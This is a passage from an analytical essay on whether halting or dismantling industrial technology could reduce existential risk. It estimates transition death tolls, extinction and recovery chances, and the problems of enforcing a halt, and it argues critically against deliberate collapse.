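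The survival argument does not depend on the asymmetry. Its proponents can count every benefit of medicine and every child's death in full and still hold that a hard life for humanity is better than none. Moen notes that Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu share several of Kaczynski's worries about technology but think it could make life much better, so they recommend research on existential risk, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation. Savulescu would add more surveillance and social or biological means of making people more cooperative.

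Without the asymmetry, though, an advocate of halting can no longer say there is nothing to lose, and the choice between freezing technology and dismantling it matters much more. A freeze would keep the share of children who die at 4 per cent or lower, while dismantling could push it back towards half.

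## How many people would die in the transition?

A freeze would leave fertiliser plants, waterworks and hospitals running, so few people need die in the transition. Dismantling industry could kill many more, because the world relies on it to feed about 8.2 billion people. The number of deaths would depend mainly on how quickly industry was dismantled and whether people with food shared it with those without.

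### What industry does for eight billion people

Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb. The Haber–Bosch process turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which factories make into fertiliser. According to Our World in Data, about half of humanity depends on this fertiliser for food. The estimate comes from a chart that Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues published in 2008, which compares the world's population with the number of people farms could have supported without nitrogen from the process. The estimated share was 44 per cent in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Our World in Data assumes that it has stayed at 48 per cent, which would be 3.9 billion people today. Two other estimates are similar, at 40 per cent around 2000 and 3.8 billion people in 2019.

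The number of people who would starve could be lower than the number synthetic fertiliser now feeds, because roughly a third of the calories in the world's crops go to livestock and people could eat much of that grain themselves. It could also be higher, because people would lose more than fertiliser. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* also credits better crop varieties, irrigation and machinery for the twentieth-century rise in yields. Tractors need diesel, many irrigation pumps need electricity, and cities need lorries, trains and ships to bring them food.

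Needs other than food may be easier to meet. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, concluded that nearly everyone could still have water, sanitation, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term. The exceptions could still number in the millions. About nine million people have type 1 diabetes, for example, and would soon die without manufactured insulin.

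One way to guess at the death toll is from how many people the Earth could support without industry. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020) cites estimates of about 10 million for foragers and as many as three billion for farmers with advanced traditional methods and a mostly vegetarian diet. A commenter on her essay pointed to a higher estimate of 100 million for foragers.

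| Way of life | People supported | Share of today's population above that number |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, lower estimate | 10 million | 99.9% |
| Foraging, higher estimate | 100 million | 98.8% |
| Farming, as in 1500 | 500 million | 94% |
| Farming, with the best traditional methods | 3 billion | 63% |

Most people would die in a rapid return to foraging, however well they prepared. It is much less clear how many would die in a return to preindustrial farming. The population in 1500 is a poor guide to how many people the land could support, because less of it had been cleared and farmers outside the Americas did not yet have potatoes or maize.

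### If industry stopped everywhere

The most detailed study of what would happen to harvests is by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They looked at maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They divided the world into cells about nine kilometres across and compared each cell's yield with its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. For each crop they fitted an equation of the form

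ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where μ is the expected yield, the x's are the inputs and local conditions, and the β's measure how much each one matters. They estimated the β's from 80 per cent of the data and tested the equation on the rest. Then they took the industrial inputs away and calculated the yields again.

In the first year, farmers in the model still have enough diesel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but no powered irrigation. From the second year, those stocks are gone. People have slaughtered most of their livestock for food and kept only working cattle, one for every five hectares. Their manure supplies about eight kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, roughly a tenth of what farmers now apply as fertiliser.

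| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Yields fall most in the places that use the most machinery and chemicals. In later years they fall by nearly 48 per cent in North America and Oceania, and by up to 75 per cent in parts of central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers already use few of these inputs, they fall by about 26 per cent on average.

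The true losses would probably be larger, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge. They had no worldwide data on crop varieties, so their model in effect assumes that farmers keep modern seed. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and there might not be enough traditional seed to replace it. The model also tends to overestimate low yields, and yields would be low without industry. It also assumes that farmers have the tools and skills they need. Working the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would require about 300 million cattle. There are more than a billion cattle, but most have never pulled a plough.

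*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, was more optimistic about hunger. It assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, about 60 per cent below today's, but calculated that people could still feed everyone if they wasted less food, stopped giving edible crops to animals and biofuel plants, grew more legumes to fix nitrogen, and burned wood from landfills for its phosphorus and potassium. With more farmland, fishing from sailing ships and food from crop residues, they could feed everyone several times over.

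Without those extra sources, there would be very little food to spare. Pre-industrial farms produced about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare. On 1.5 billion hectares, that would give each person now alive about 240 kilograms a year, or about 2,500 calories a day. Refugee agencies plan for 2,100 calories a day. The remaining 400 or so would have to cover the next year's seed, losses to rot and rats, and any grain fed to oxen.

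Food would also have to reach the cities. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) treats transport as a serious obstacle even if the world grows enough food. A city of ten million people would need about 6,600 tonnes a day. At half a tonne per ox cart, more than 13,000 full carts would have to arrive every day, many from over 100 kilometres away. Much of the urban population would therefore have to move to the countryside.

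Denkenberger and colleagues think that preparation costing only about $30 million could help a good deal. The money would pay for emergency radios, tested instructions for making hand tools and carts, and government plans for moving people. The answers of an audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference implied that such preparation would reduce the long-term damage to humanity's prospects by 40 per cent on average, but one of the researchers put the reduction at 3 per cent. Both figures are guesses, and neither is an estimate of lives saved.

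All these studies are about sudden disasters. People who dismantled industry on purpose could spend decades breeding oxen, saving seed and learning to farm before they shut anything down, and far fewer would die. But the disaster plans are meant to keep people alive until they can repair the damage, whereas dismantling would be permanent. The plans also rely on worldwide cooperation, and forcing city people onto farms has been disastrous. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities in 1975, and within four years about a fifth of the population or more had died. The regime murdered many of them, so this is not a fair test of a voluntary move, but it is hard to see how billions of people would all move voluntarily.

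A rapid return to farming could therefore kill almost anywhere between some millions and more than seven billion people. The low end requires nearly everything to go right, and I would be surprised by a death toll under a billion.

### Shrinking slowly

Nobody would have to starve if the population fell first, through low birth rates. If it falls by a fraction d every year, the time it takes to go from P₀ people to P is

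t = ln(P₀/P) / −ln(1 − d).

At 1 per cent a year, 8.2 billion people become 500 million in about 280 years and 10 million in about 670. This requires about 1.5 children per woman, which is more than many countries in Europe and East Asia have now. Faster declines are possible, but they would leave few young people to look after the old:

| Yearly decline | Children per woman | Years to 500 million | Years to 10 million |
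|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 280 | 670 |
| 2% | 1.1 | 140 | 330 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 90 | 220 |

The risk of catastrophe continues while the population shrinks. At Ord's one-in-six risk per century, humanity would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 280 years and a 30 per cent chance of lasting 670. At 90 per cent per century, the chance of lasting even 280 years would be about one in 600. Advocates who think catastrophe is close enough to justify drastic action must therefore expect the humane version to come too late, while those who think there is time for it must explain why humanity should not use that time to make technology safer instead.

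If three billion people really could live by traditional farming, the population would not have to fall nearly as far. At 1 per cent a year, the decline would take about a century, and the chance of surviving that long at Ord's rate of risk would be 83 per cent. That makes the conflict milder, but a century would still be too long for an advocate who expects disaster within decades.

Counting expected lives makes the conflict worse. A 40 per cent chance of losing a million years of farming means an expected loss of more than five trillion lives. By this count, a sudden dismantling that kills seven or eight billion people is better than a gradual one that kills nobody, which is one more reason to distrust the count.

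A better option is to freeze technology first and shrink the population afterwards. New inventions would immediately stop adding to the danger, and the main remaining threat would be existing weapons. At Ord's figure for nuclear war, one in a thousand per century, humanity would have a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving the 280 years. But the freeze itself would remove nearly all the danger, so if it could hold for 280 years, an advocate would need another reason to dismantle anything.

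### Could a collapse kill everyone?

A sudden dismantling might also cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Rodriguez examined the risk of extinction from collapses in general, using three cases. If a disaster killed half of humanity and left buildings, roads and the climate intact, she thought it exceedingly unlikely that the collapse of food, water and power systems would lead to extinction within about a generation. If it killed 90 per cent and brought on severe cooling, she still thought extinction very unlikely. If it killed 99.99 per cent, leaving 800,000 people, she thought extinction fairly unlikely. She did not expect extinction to become more likely than survival until the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

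Rodriguez's main reason for thinking extinction unlikely is that survivors would live in many separate groups, all of which would have to die out. If there are k groups and each dies out independently with probability p, the chance that they all do is p^k. Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then only 45 per cent. If each group's chance is 90 per cent, which Rodriguez considers the highest plausible figure, the chance of extinction is about one in 5,000.

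Between one and two billion people already live by small-scale farming, and other survivors could eat stored food while they learned to farm. Rodriguez estimates that leftover supplies would feed billions of people for several months to a year, or a much smaller population for a decade or more.

This calculation depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. If there were a 5 per cent chance of an event that killed every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges the problem and argues that droughts, floods and most epidemics would stay regional among scattered people who rarely travelled. That seems right for natural disasters, but less clearly so for war.

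Critics have found her estimates both too pessimistic and too optimistic. One thought she was far too pessimistic about the mildest case, in which she expects fighting over supplies to cut four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. This critic pointed out that half as many people would need half as much food, and that they could keep the best half of the farmland and the power stations. The Black Death did not reduce food per survivor. But that reply holds only if people are free to keep industry running, and in a dismantling they would not be. Another critic feared that starving people would hunt and gather edible species to extinction, so the land would support fewer foragers than it did in prehistory.

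Rodriguez argues that survivors who could barely feed themselves would be unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction, and could not reach everyone if they did. A third critic replied that some groups might regain such weapons before anyone had restored law, treaties or a balance of power, and that people fight for revenge and status as well as food. Another commenter added that two sides who both want peace may still fight if each fears the other will strike first.

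These worries are stronger for a deliberate dismantling than for Rodriguez's cases, because the nuclear-armed states would all still exist at the start. Each would be asking its people to accept hunger while watching for signs that its rivals were keeping some industry. Whichever state kept its industry longest could dominate the rest. A nuclear war in those conditions would be much worse than the loss of industry alone. *Catastrophic risks to food*, from ALLFED, a research organisation some of whose members worked on the crop studies, estimates that nuclear war could destroy up to about 90 per cent of world food production, against 48 per cent of staple crops for a total loss of industry. Researchers disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate, so the 90 per cent figure may be too high. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole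 and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people could survive even ten years of both disasters together on foods that need little sunlight and no factories, but the planning and cooperation this would take are hard to imagine just after a nuclear war.

Extinction would still be unlikely. Denkenberger and colleagues, who worry about the loss of industry more than almost anyone, agree that losing it probably would not kill everybody directly. But to justify sudden dismantling, an advocate would have to show that it is less risky than freezing technology and shrinking slowly, which would carry a risk of about 0.3 per cent on Ord's figure for nuclear war. Rodriguez calls extinction "very unlikely" even with 90 per cent of people dead and a damaged climate, but that means a chance of between 1 and 10 per cent. One critic thought even 1 per cent too high, and a collapse without a war would be safer.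 But nobody knows enough to put the risk of a sudden dismantling reliably below 0.3 per cent, so even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would have no good reason to prefer it.

### Would a later collapse be worse?

Kaczynski thought that a later breakdown would kill even more people, and this view has some merit. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, says in the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'* (2025) that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome, and that past collapses often benefited most of the population. But he expects a modern collapse to be disastrous for everyone, because states now have nuclear weapons and most people could no longer go back to farming or foraging. In his book *Goliath's Curse*, he argues that it would probably last a long time too.

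Kemp, however, compares the present with the distant past, and Kaczynski needs a comparison between the present and the future. Population alone gives him little support. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. If 500 million people survived a collapse whenever it came, one today would kill 7.7 billion and one at the peak would kill 9.8 billion. Causing a collapse now would therefore reduce expected deaths only if a collapse at the peak were otherwise more than 79 per cent likely, and in 1995 Kaczynski was not sure that a later collapse would happen. Once the population had fallen below today's 8.2 billion, a collapse would kill fewer people than one now.

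Even if a later collapse were certain, delaying it would let most people alive now live out their lives. Sixty more years with nine or ten billion people, instead of 500 million, would add more than 500 billion years of human life. Had industry collapsed when Kaczynski's manifesto appeared, billions would have died, and most of the roughly four billion people born since then would never have lived.

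The primitivist has to show that a later collapse would be worse in kind, for example because it would leave no survivors or a ruined biosphere. That would take evidence that collapse is nearly certain whatever people do, and that the later it came, the far fewer people would survive it. The primitivist would also need evidence that the danger would grow faster than people could reduce it by storing food, making farms less dependent on factory inputs, or having fewer children. Nobody has produced such evidence. The best candidate for a danger that grows this way is weapons. One of Rodriguez's critics thought that the risk of extinction through war lay mostly in a future with far larger and deadlier arsenals than today's. If that is right, waiting could be dangerous, but the obvious remedy is to limit the arsenals.

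## Would technological civilisation come back?

If people gave up industry, their descendants might rebuild it. This creates a dilemma for advocates of halting, because a permanent halt would give up most of humanity's potential, while a temporary one would let the danger return, possibly after billions of people had died. Advocates can argue either that the halt would last and the resulting future would be good enough, or that it would end but humanity would do better on a second attempt.

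A freeze would be the easiest halt to undo, because it leaves laboratories standing and could end whenever a government changed its mind. Dismantling looks more permanent, since people would have to rebuild mines, foundries and power stations before they could invent anything new. But even a long halt might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can still reverse it, since societies might stay poor for centuries and still recover. For a halt to last a million years on average, as the earlier comparisons assumed, the chance of anyone restarting industry would have to be about one in a million per year.

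### Farming began many times, industry once

After the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world began farming independently, within about 5,000 years of one another. Rodriguez takes this as evidence that people readily start to farm once the climate is stable enough. She wrote her study of recovery, a sequel to her essay on extinction, in 2019 and 2020, and published it two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong and that she had become more pessimistic. Her main new worry was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder, and that temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to fall again.

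The industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Other societies may have come close. Rome had a growing population, rising coal production, extensive trade and some respect for property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had printing, blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried hundreds of tons, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Some historians think that expanding markets were enough to start an industrial revolution, and that Rome and China were unlucky. Others think it also took abundant natural resources, or a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

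We can infer little from a single industrial revolution about how rare the right conditions are. British methods spread so quickly that no other country had time to develop its own, so we would expect to see only one industrial revolution even if other countries would later have industrialised independently. Jebari (2019), in *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, approached the question through cultural evolution and through biologists' debate about how far the forms of life depend on chance. By 1800, few societies were still separate enough to be compared in the way biologists compare species that evolved on separate continents.

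Naudé's *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* takes a more pessimistic approach, using a model of "hard steps", developments so unlikely that they would usually take longer than the time available. Naudé assumes that there were six and dates the start of the industrial revolution to about 1700. He is arguing that industrial growth will end fatally, perhaps within 900 years, rather than forecasting a recovery. If industry did depend on a hard step, a second industrial revolution could take a very long time. But the number of steps is an assumption, and survivors would start with some existing knowledge.

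### Books, scrap and coal

Anyone rebuilding industry would already know that engines, vaccines and electric motors are possible, and would probably have instructions too. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. Old tools would also save time. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to make, but a survivor who found one could use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

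People sometimes lose useful skills. The inhabitants of one of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon, a concrete building, still stood in Rome. Rodriguez thinks books now make such losses much less likely. Books would certainly help, but the Roman architect Vitruvius had described concrete in a book that survived. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) points out that recognising a bicycle is different from being able to ride one, and that future readers might need a long time to work out what stored knowledge means. Small populations are also more likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small population has few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

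Metals would in some ways be easier to get than they were in 1700, because people have already mined and refined them. Survivors could melt down girders and cars. Steel left in the open would eventually rust away, but the rust could be smelted like iron ore, since both are mostly iron oxide.

Fuel is a harder problem, because making steel, glass, cement and fertiliser takes a great deal of heat. Most of that heat comes from fossil fuels, and miners have already dug up much of the most accessible coal. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who wrote a handbook for rebuilding civilisation, has considered whether people could industrialise without these fuels. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thinks the best chance would be to combine wood burning with renewable energy. In an interview with 80,000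 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he expected a rebuilt civilisation to develop along a different path from ours. The philosopher William MacAskill cites the needs of such survivors as another reason to stop burning coal now.

There is still some coal near the surface. Rodriguez notes that the open-pit North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Wood could also replace some coal. If a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, matching the heat from Britain's 1850 coal would take about 15 million hectares, more than the area of England, and at least twice that if people turned the wood into charcoal first. Even double that area is less than 1 per cent of the world's forests. A well-wooded country could therefore begin an industrial revolution without coal, but it seems unlikely that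 billions of people could live as Europeans do now. Researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average European uses about 40,000.

Scarce fuel might therefore make a recovery slow and poor without preventing it. *Why didn't the Roman Empire have an industrial revolution?* finds it implausible that, if Britain had had hardly any coal, the world would still be pre-industrial a thousand years later. This is only an intuition, and a reader of one essay on recovery has argued instead that industry was possible only because of finite fuels and will never return once they have gone. But a halt meant to last a million years leaves a lot of time for a slow recovery. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), on how long civilisations might remain detectable from space, accepts that depleted resources could hold back a later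 civilisation, but suggests that recovery could still be quick compared with how long the Earth will stay habitable.

Even a poor recovered civilisation would not necessarily be safe. A society with a tenth of our energy might never have mass air travel but could still run biological laboratories. Coal depletion would then keep people from much of the prosperity of industrial life without protecting them from some of its worst dangers.

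Blanco and colleagues simulated repeated collapse and recovery over a thousand years. In their model, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a fixed time and restarts with a fraction of the original stock. They ran ten scenarios 200 times each, and in seven of them civilisation collapsed in every run. In the scenario called "Living with the Land", the first stock lasts 240 years. After a century of dormancy, civilisation restarts with a tenth of the original stock, which lasts 24 years, and then collapses again. It is active for 38 per cent of the thousand years.

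The model cannot show whether industry would return, because it assumes that it does, and its values are assumptions too. Oddly, the low-impact society of "Living with the Land" uses up resources faster than any of the others. But the model illustrates how a civilisation that restarts with far fewer resources may not last long. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure about many. A deliberate collapse would therefore use up one of what may be only a few chances to recover.

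### How long would it take?

Jehn (2024) estimates in *How long until recovery after collapse?* that rebuilding technological civilisation would take perhaps 5,000 years if people had to start again from foraging. This is the sum of three stages. Going from foraging to settled farming takes about 2,000 years, judging by the archaeology of the Near East. Going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state takes about 2,500, according to a study of 23 historical sequences. Going from there to a modern economy takes about 500, judging by the share of people who work on farms. The full range is 3,400 to 8,500 years. These figures assume good conditions and that each stage happens, and Jehn calls the chance of getting past the pre-industrial stage "quite uncertain".

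Rodriguez assumes that farming would return quickly, and treats industrialisation as something that can happen to a farming society in any year. If the average wait is m years, the chance that it has happened within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m).

She sets m at 10,000 years, or at 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then multiplies the speed of recovery by several factors to account for what survivors would inherit: 0.5 to 1.5 for resources and leftover equipment, 1.1 to 2 for knowledge, 1.1 to 3 for faster population growth, 5 to 10 for institutions and values, and 0.9 to 1 for a possible aversion to technology. Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast.

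Much of this acceleration comes from institutions, and Rodriguez admits that this factor is very speculative. Without it, recovery could take nearly twice as long as industrialisation did the first time:

| Estimate | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| Jehn, from foraging | 3,400–8,500 |
| Rodriguez, best guess | 100–3,700 |
| Rodriguez, if Britain was very lucky | 1,000–33,000 |
| Rodriguez's best guess without the institutions factor | 1,100–18,000 |
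| The same, if Britain was very lucky | 10,000–165,000 |

A commenter on her study thought recovery would be faster than even her best guess, and expected most collapsed societies to have twentieth-century technology within ten years.

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. But this is only the chance that natural disasters would not wipe people out first, assuming a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, and it takes for granted that people who survive long enough will industrialise. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, which the record of our own species cannot rule out, the chance of lasting 33,000 years would fall to about 68 per cent. A recovery chance of around 90 per cent seems reasonable to me, most likely after some centuries or a few thousand years, but nobody could defend these numbers very precisely.

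### Could anyone make the halt permanent?

Kaczynski wanted to ensure that nobody could rebuild industrial society after it collapsed. His manifesto called for burning technical books, and argued that technology which depends on large organisations disappears when they fail. After the fall of Rome, a village craftsman could still build a water wheel, but people let the aqueducts decay and forgot how to keep cities clean. Kaczynski thought rebuilding industry would take centuries, because people would first have to make the tools that industry depends on.

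Kaczynski may well have been right that industrial society would take centuries to return, but the survival argument needs a much longer halt. He conceded that industrial society might eventually develop again, and saw no use in worrying about what would happen in 500 or 1,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about the freedom of the next few generations could hold that view, but it doesn't help an advocate who asks people to give up industry for the sake of humanity's next million years.

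Erasing the knowledge would be extremely difficult. People would have to destroy the contents of millions of libraries, along with private books and computers, and then stop everyone who remembered the contents from teaching their children. Even if they succeeded, the knowledge could be rediscovered, because destroying physics books would not change how atoms behave. Bostrom points out that if people forgot a dangerous discovery, they would make it again once they resumed the relevant research.

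Some communities have resisted industry, and survivors might treat its ruins as a warning against rebuilding it. Rodriguez doubts that such an aversion would last, because every group would have to share it and keep it despite the obvious benefits of better tools. If 100 independent societies each had a one in a thousand chance per century of restarting industry, the chance that none would do so is about 37 per cent over 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 over 10,000 years. A permanent halt would therefore probably need enforcement, and Rodriguez observes that coercing the whole world probably takes advanced weapons and surveillance.

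If the halt is only temporary, its value is much lower than the earlier comparisons suggested. Five thousand years of farming by 500 million people contain about 7 × 10^10 lives, a two-hundredth of the million-year total. Call this number L. Let W be the expected value of the technological future and r the chance that humanity survives the halt and regains industry. If people would face the same danger after recovering, the halt is worth L + rW, which is better than carrying on only if

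L > (1 − r)W.

If r is 90 per cent, W must be below about 7 × 10^11 lives. W is well below this limit for a civilisation that faces a one-in-six risk every century for ever, even after we subtract the deaths in the transition. But if the civilisation has a 5 per cent chance of the 10^16 lives that Bostrom thinks possible on Earth, W is about 700 times too high. Delay alone is therefore a good reason to halt only for someone who already thinks that technological civilisation has very little future.

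### A second attempt

A subtler case for a temporary collapse is that it would give humanity another chance. Let s be the chance that the present civilisation avoids existential catastrophe, and s2 the chance that a recovered one does. If we ignore the deaths and the delay, collapse improves humanity's prospects only if

r × s2 > s.

*Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*, an ironic post on the forum LessWrong, stated this reasoning openly. It suggested that values would survive a collapse better than technology would, so people would have more time to become wise before facing the most dangerous inventions again. It then gave reasons against trying to cause a collapse. A collapse might kill everyone, or leave alive only people who had no part in modern moral progress. It might strengthen worse governments, and birth rates might stay too low for rebuilding. A failed attempt would discredit its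 supporters, and causing so much suffering is wrong if there is another way. The post concluded that striving for collapse was "probably (60%) not a good idea", though its author later admitted that the reasoning behind the figure was imprecise.

One reader objected that nobody had argued for collapse. The author replied that many people who discuss existential risk must have had the thought, and offered an informal rule. Longtermists should apparently find collapse desirable if the risk of existential catastrophe this century is greater than the chance that civilisation never recovers from a collapse, and if a future society has a better than even chance of reaching modernity better organised than ours to deal with the danger.

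This rule is wrong. Suppose a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent. Then s is 80 per cent and r is 90 per cent, so s2 has to exceed 0.8/0.9, or about 89 per cent. Suppose also that the new civilisation has a 60 per cent chance of being better organised, and that its chance of survival is 95 per cent if it is and 70 per cent if it isn't. Both of the rule's conditions hold, but s2 is only 85 per cent, and humanity's overall chance of success falls from 80 per cent to 76.5 per cent.

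The rule fails because c measures how likely the new civilisation is to be better, not how much better it would be. Even if the successor were certain to be better organised, a small improvement might not make up for the risk of never recovering. It is necessary but not sufficient that a exceeds b. If it did not, even a perfectly safe successor could not make up the loss.

| Risk now | Chance of recovery | s2 must exceed |
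|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 82% |
| 20% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% |
| 95% | 90% | 5.6% |

The last row shows that the pessimist has a real argument. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95 per cent likely needs the second attempt to have only a slightly better chance of avoiding it than the first, 5.6 per cent instead of 5. The post's author similarly said that the question becomes interesting for somebody who is extremely pessimistic about AI and optimistic about moral progress without technology.

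Whether s2 would be even slightly higher than s depends on why catastrophe is likely. If some technology destroys any civilisation that discovers it, the successors will discover it too. If competition always rewards the reckless, as Kaczynski believed, it will also reward them in the next civilisation. A second civilisation should do better only if ours has some particular defect that its successor would lack. Survivors might have learned which inventions to avoid, but they might also know roughly how to make them.

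The argument also leaves out the chance that humanity will get a second attempt anyway. Many of the disasters that could destroy the present civilisation would leave enough people alive to rebuild it. Causing a collapse now would sacrifice the first attempt for a second one that might still be possible if the first failed.

Other people in the discussion were harsher. One imagined 1,000 worlds in which somebody deliberately caused a collapse, and thought that perhaps five would turn out well. The author disputed this for collapses that allowed society to rebuild, but whether a collapse would allow that is part of the question. Another participant raised the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each carry out a harmful act alone, it tends to happen because only one of them has to overestimate its benefits. Anybody who favours collapse while nearly everyone else rejects it therefore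 has good reason to suspect that they are mistaken.

### Would the successors be wiser?

*Odds of recovering values after collapse*, a question on an online forum, divides recovery into the chance that technology returns and the chance that good values return if it does. It counts democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as good values. The first chance corresponds to r. The second bears on s2 but differs from it, because a decent society can still be bad at handling dangerous inventions; a democracy, for example, built and used the first nuclear weapons.

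Many longtermists expect a catastrophe to make people's values worse. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) warned that a severe enough catastrophe could change civilisation's long-term course for the worse even if humanity survived. MacAskill expects people to be less cooperative, trusting and impartial after a catastrophe, and less open to new moral ideas. He also thinks the world today is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again.

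The forum writer OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, thinks this is too confident. He imagines a nuclear war that leaves fewer than a billion people. The countries likely to suffer least include Australia and New Zealand, which are unusually democratic. Communities that cooperate may survive better than ruthless loners, and people would probably remember that slavery is wrong. If open political institutions help economies grow, democracies may also reindustrialise first.

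Some of this evidence is thin. OscarD had an AI system compile a list of 74 major civilisations and checked the doubtful cases himself. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. If each new society had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one of 30 would do so is about 81 per cent. But the society that industrialises first and comes to dominate the others matters most, and it might not be a democratic one. The argument about Australia and New Zealand also applies to nuclear war, but it would not help much in a deliberate dismantling, where the advantage would go to whichever state secretly kept its factories.

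The length of the recovery creates another difficulty. OscarD thinks memories of democracy could remain fairly strong for tens or hundreds of years, but perhaps not for thousands. Rodriguez also expects institutions and values to outlast machines, and this is her main reason for expecting a fast recovery. The surviving institutions and values that might make a second civilisation wiser would therefore also bring the danger back sooner. If recovery took many thousands of years instead, people would have plenty of time to reflect, but there is little reason to expect them to spend it preparing for technologies they had forgotten.

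MacAskill and OscarD both think a catastrophe would do little to make survivors more careful, and OscarD adds that it could instead leave nations trusting each other less. Denkenberger replied to OscarD that even temporarily worse values could do permanent damage. A recovering world might fall under a global totalitarian government that nobody could remove, or it might build powerful AI while its values were worse and pass those values on to the AI. Either would count as an existential catastrophe and reduce s2, even if people would eventually have become as decent as they are now.

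## Could a halt be enforced without a permanent world dictatorship?

A worldwide halt would end as soon as anyone broke it, and whoever did could gain great power over those who kept it, so somebody would have to police it everywhere. A force strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to rule the world indefinitely, which many people would fear almost as much as the catastrophe itself.

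### Why one defector is enough

The American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler set out the problem in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another, all but one of them peaceful. The ambitious tribe wipes out one neighbour, conquers and absorbs another, and drives a third into a remote and undesirable place. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by becoming more like the aggressor. All four outcomes spread the aggressor's way of life. A single tribe can therefore force the rest to compete for power, even if all the others want peace.

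Technology is an obvious source of such power. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and overseas conquest were in effect a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them. A society that gave up its machines would be similarly vulnerable to any society that kept them.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to give up advanced technology. If both do, they live by farming, and each gets a future worth 10. If both keep it, they race each other, and catastrophe is 95 per cent likely. A good outcome would be worth 100, so each can expect 5. If only one keeps it, there is no race and the risk falls to 50 per cent. That country would also dominate the other, so a good outcome would be worth 120 to it and it can expect 60. The country that gave up its technology can expect only 1.

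| | B gives up technology | B keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| A gives up technology | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 60 |
| A keeps it | A 60, B 1 | A 5, B 5 |

A and B each do better by keeping their technology, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep it and can expect 5 each, although they could have had 10 each if both had given it up.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how dangerous one country's technology is without a race. If the risk were still 95 per cent, a lone defector could expect only 6. Each country would then prefer to give up its technology if the other did, and two governments that trusted each other would not need anyone to enforce the halt. But in this example, a government that put the risk below about 92 per cent would still defect, and most specialists put the risk from AI far lower than that.

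If each of the world's roughly 195 countries had an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting from the halt in a given decade, the chance that none would do so would be about 14 per cent. For the halt to last a million years on average, each country's chance of defecting would have to be about one in 200 million per year.

The temptation to cheat is much weaker in a freeze than in a dismantling. A country that secretly keeps its factories while others dismantle theirs is already far ahead, whereas one that breaks a freeze starts level with its neighbours, who still have armies and can respond before it has invented anything decisive.

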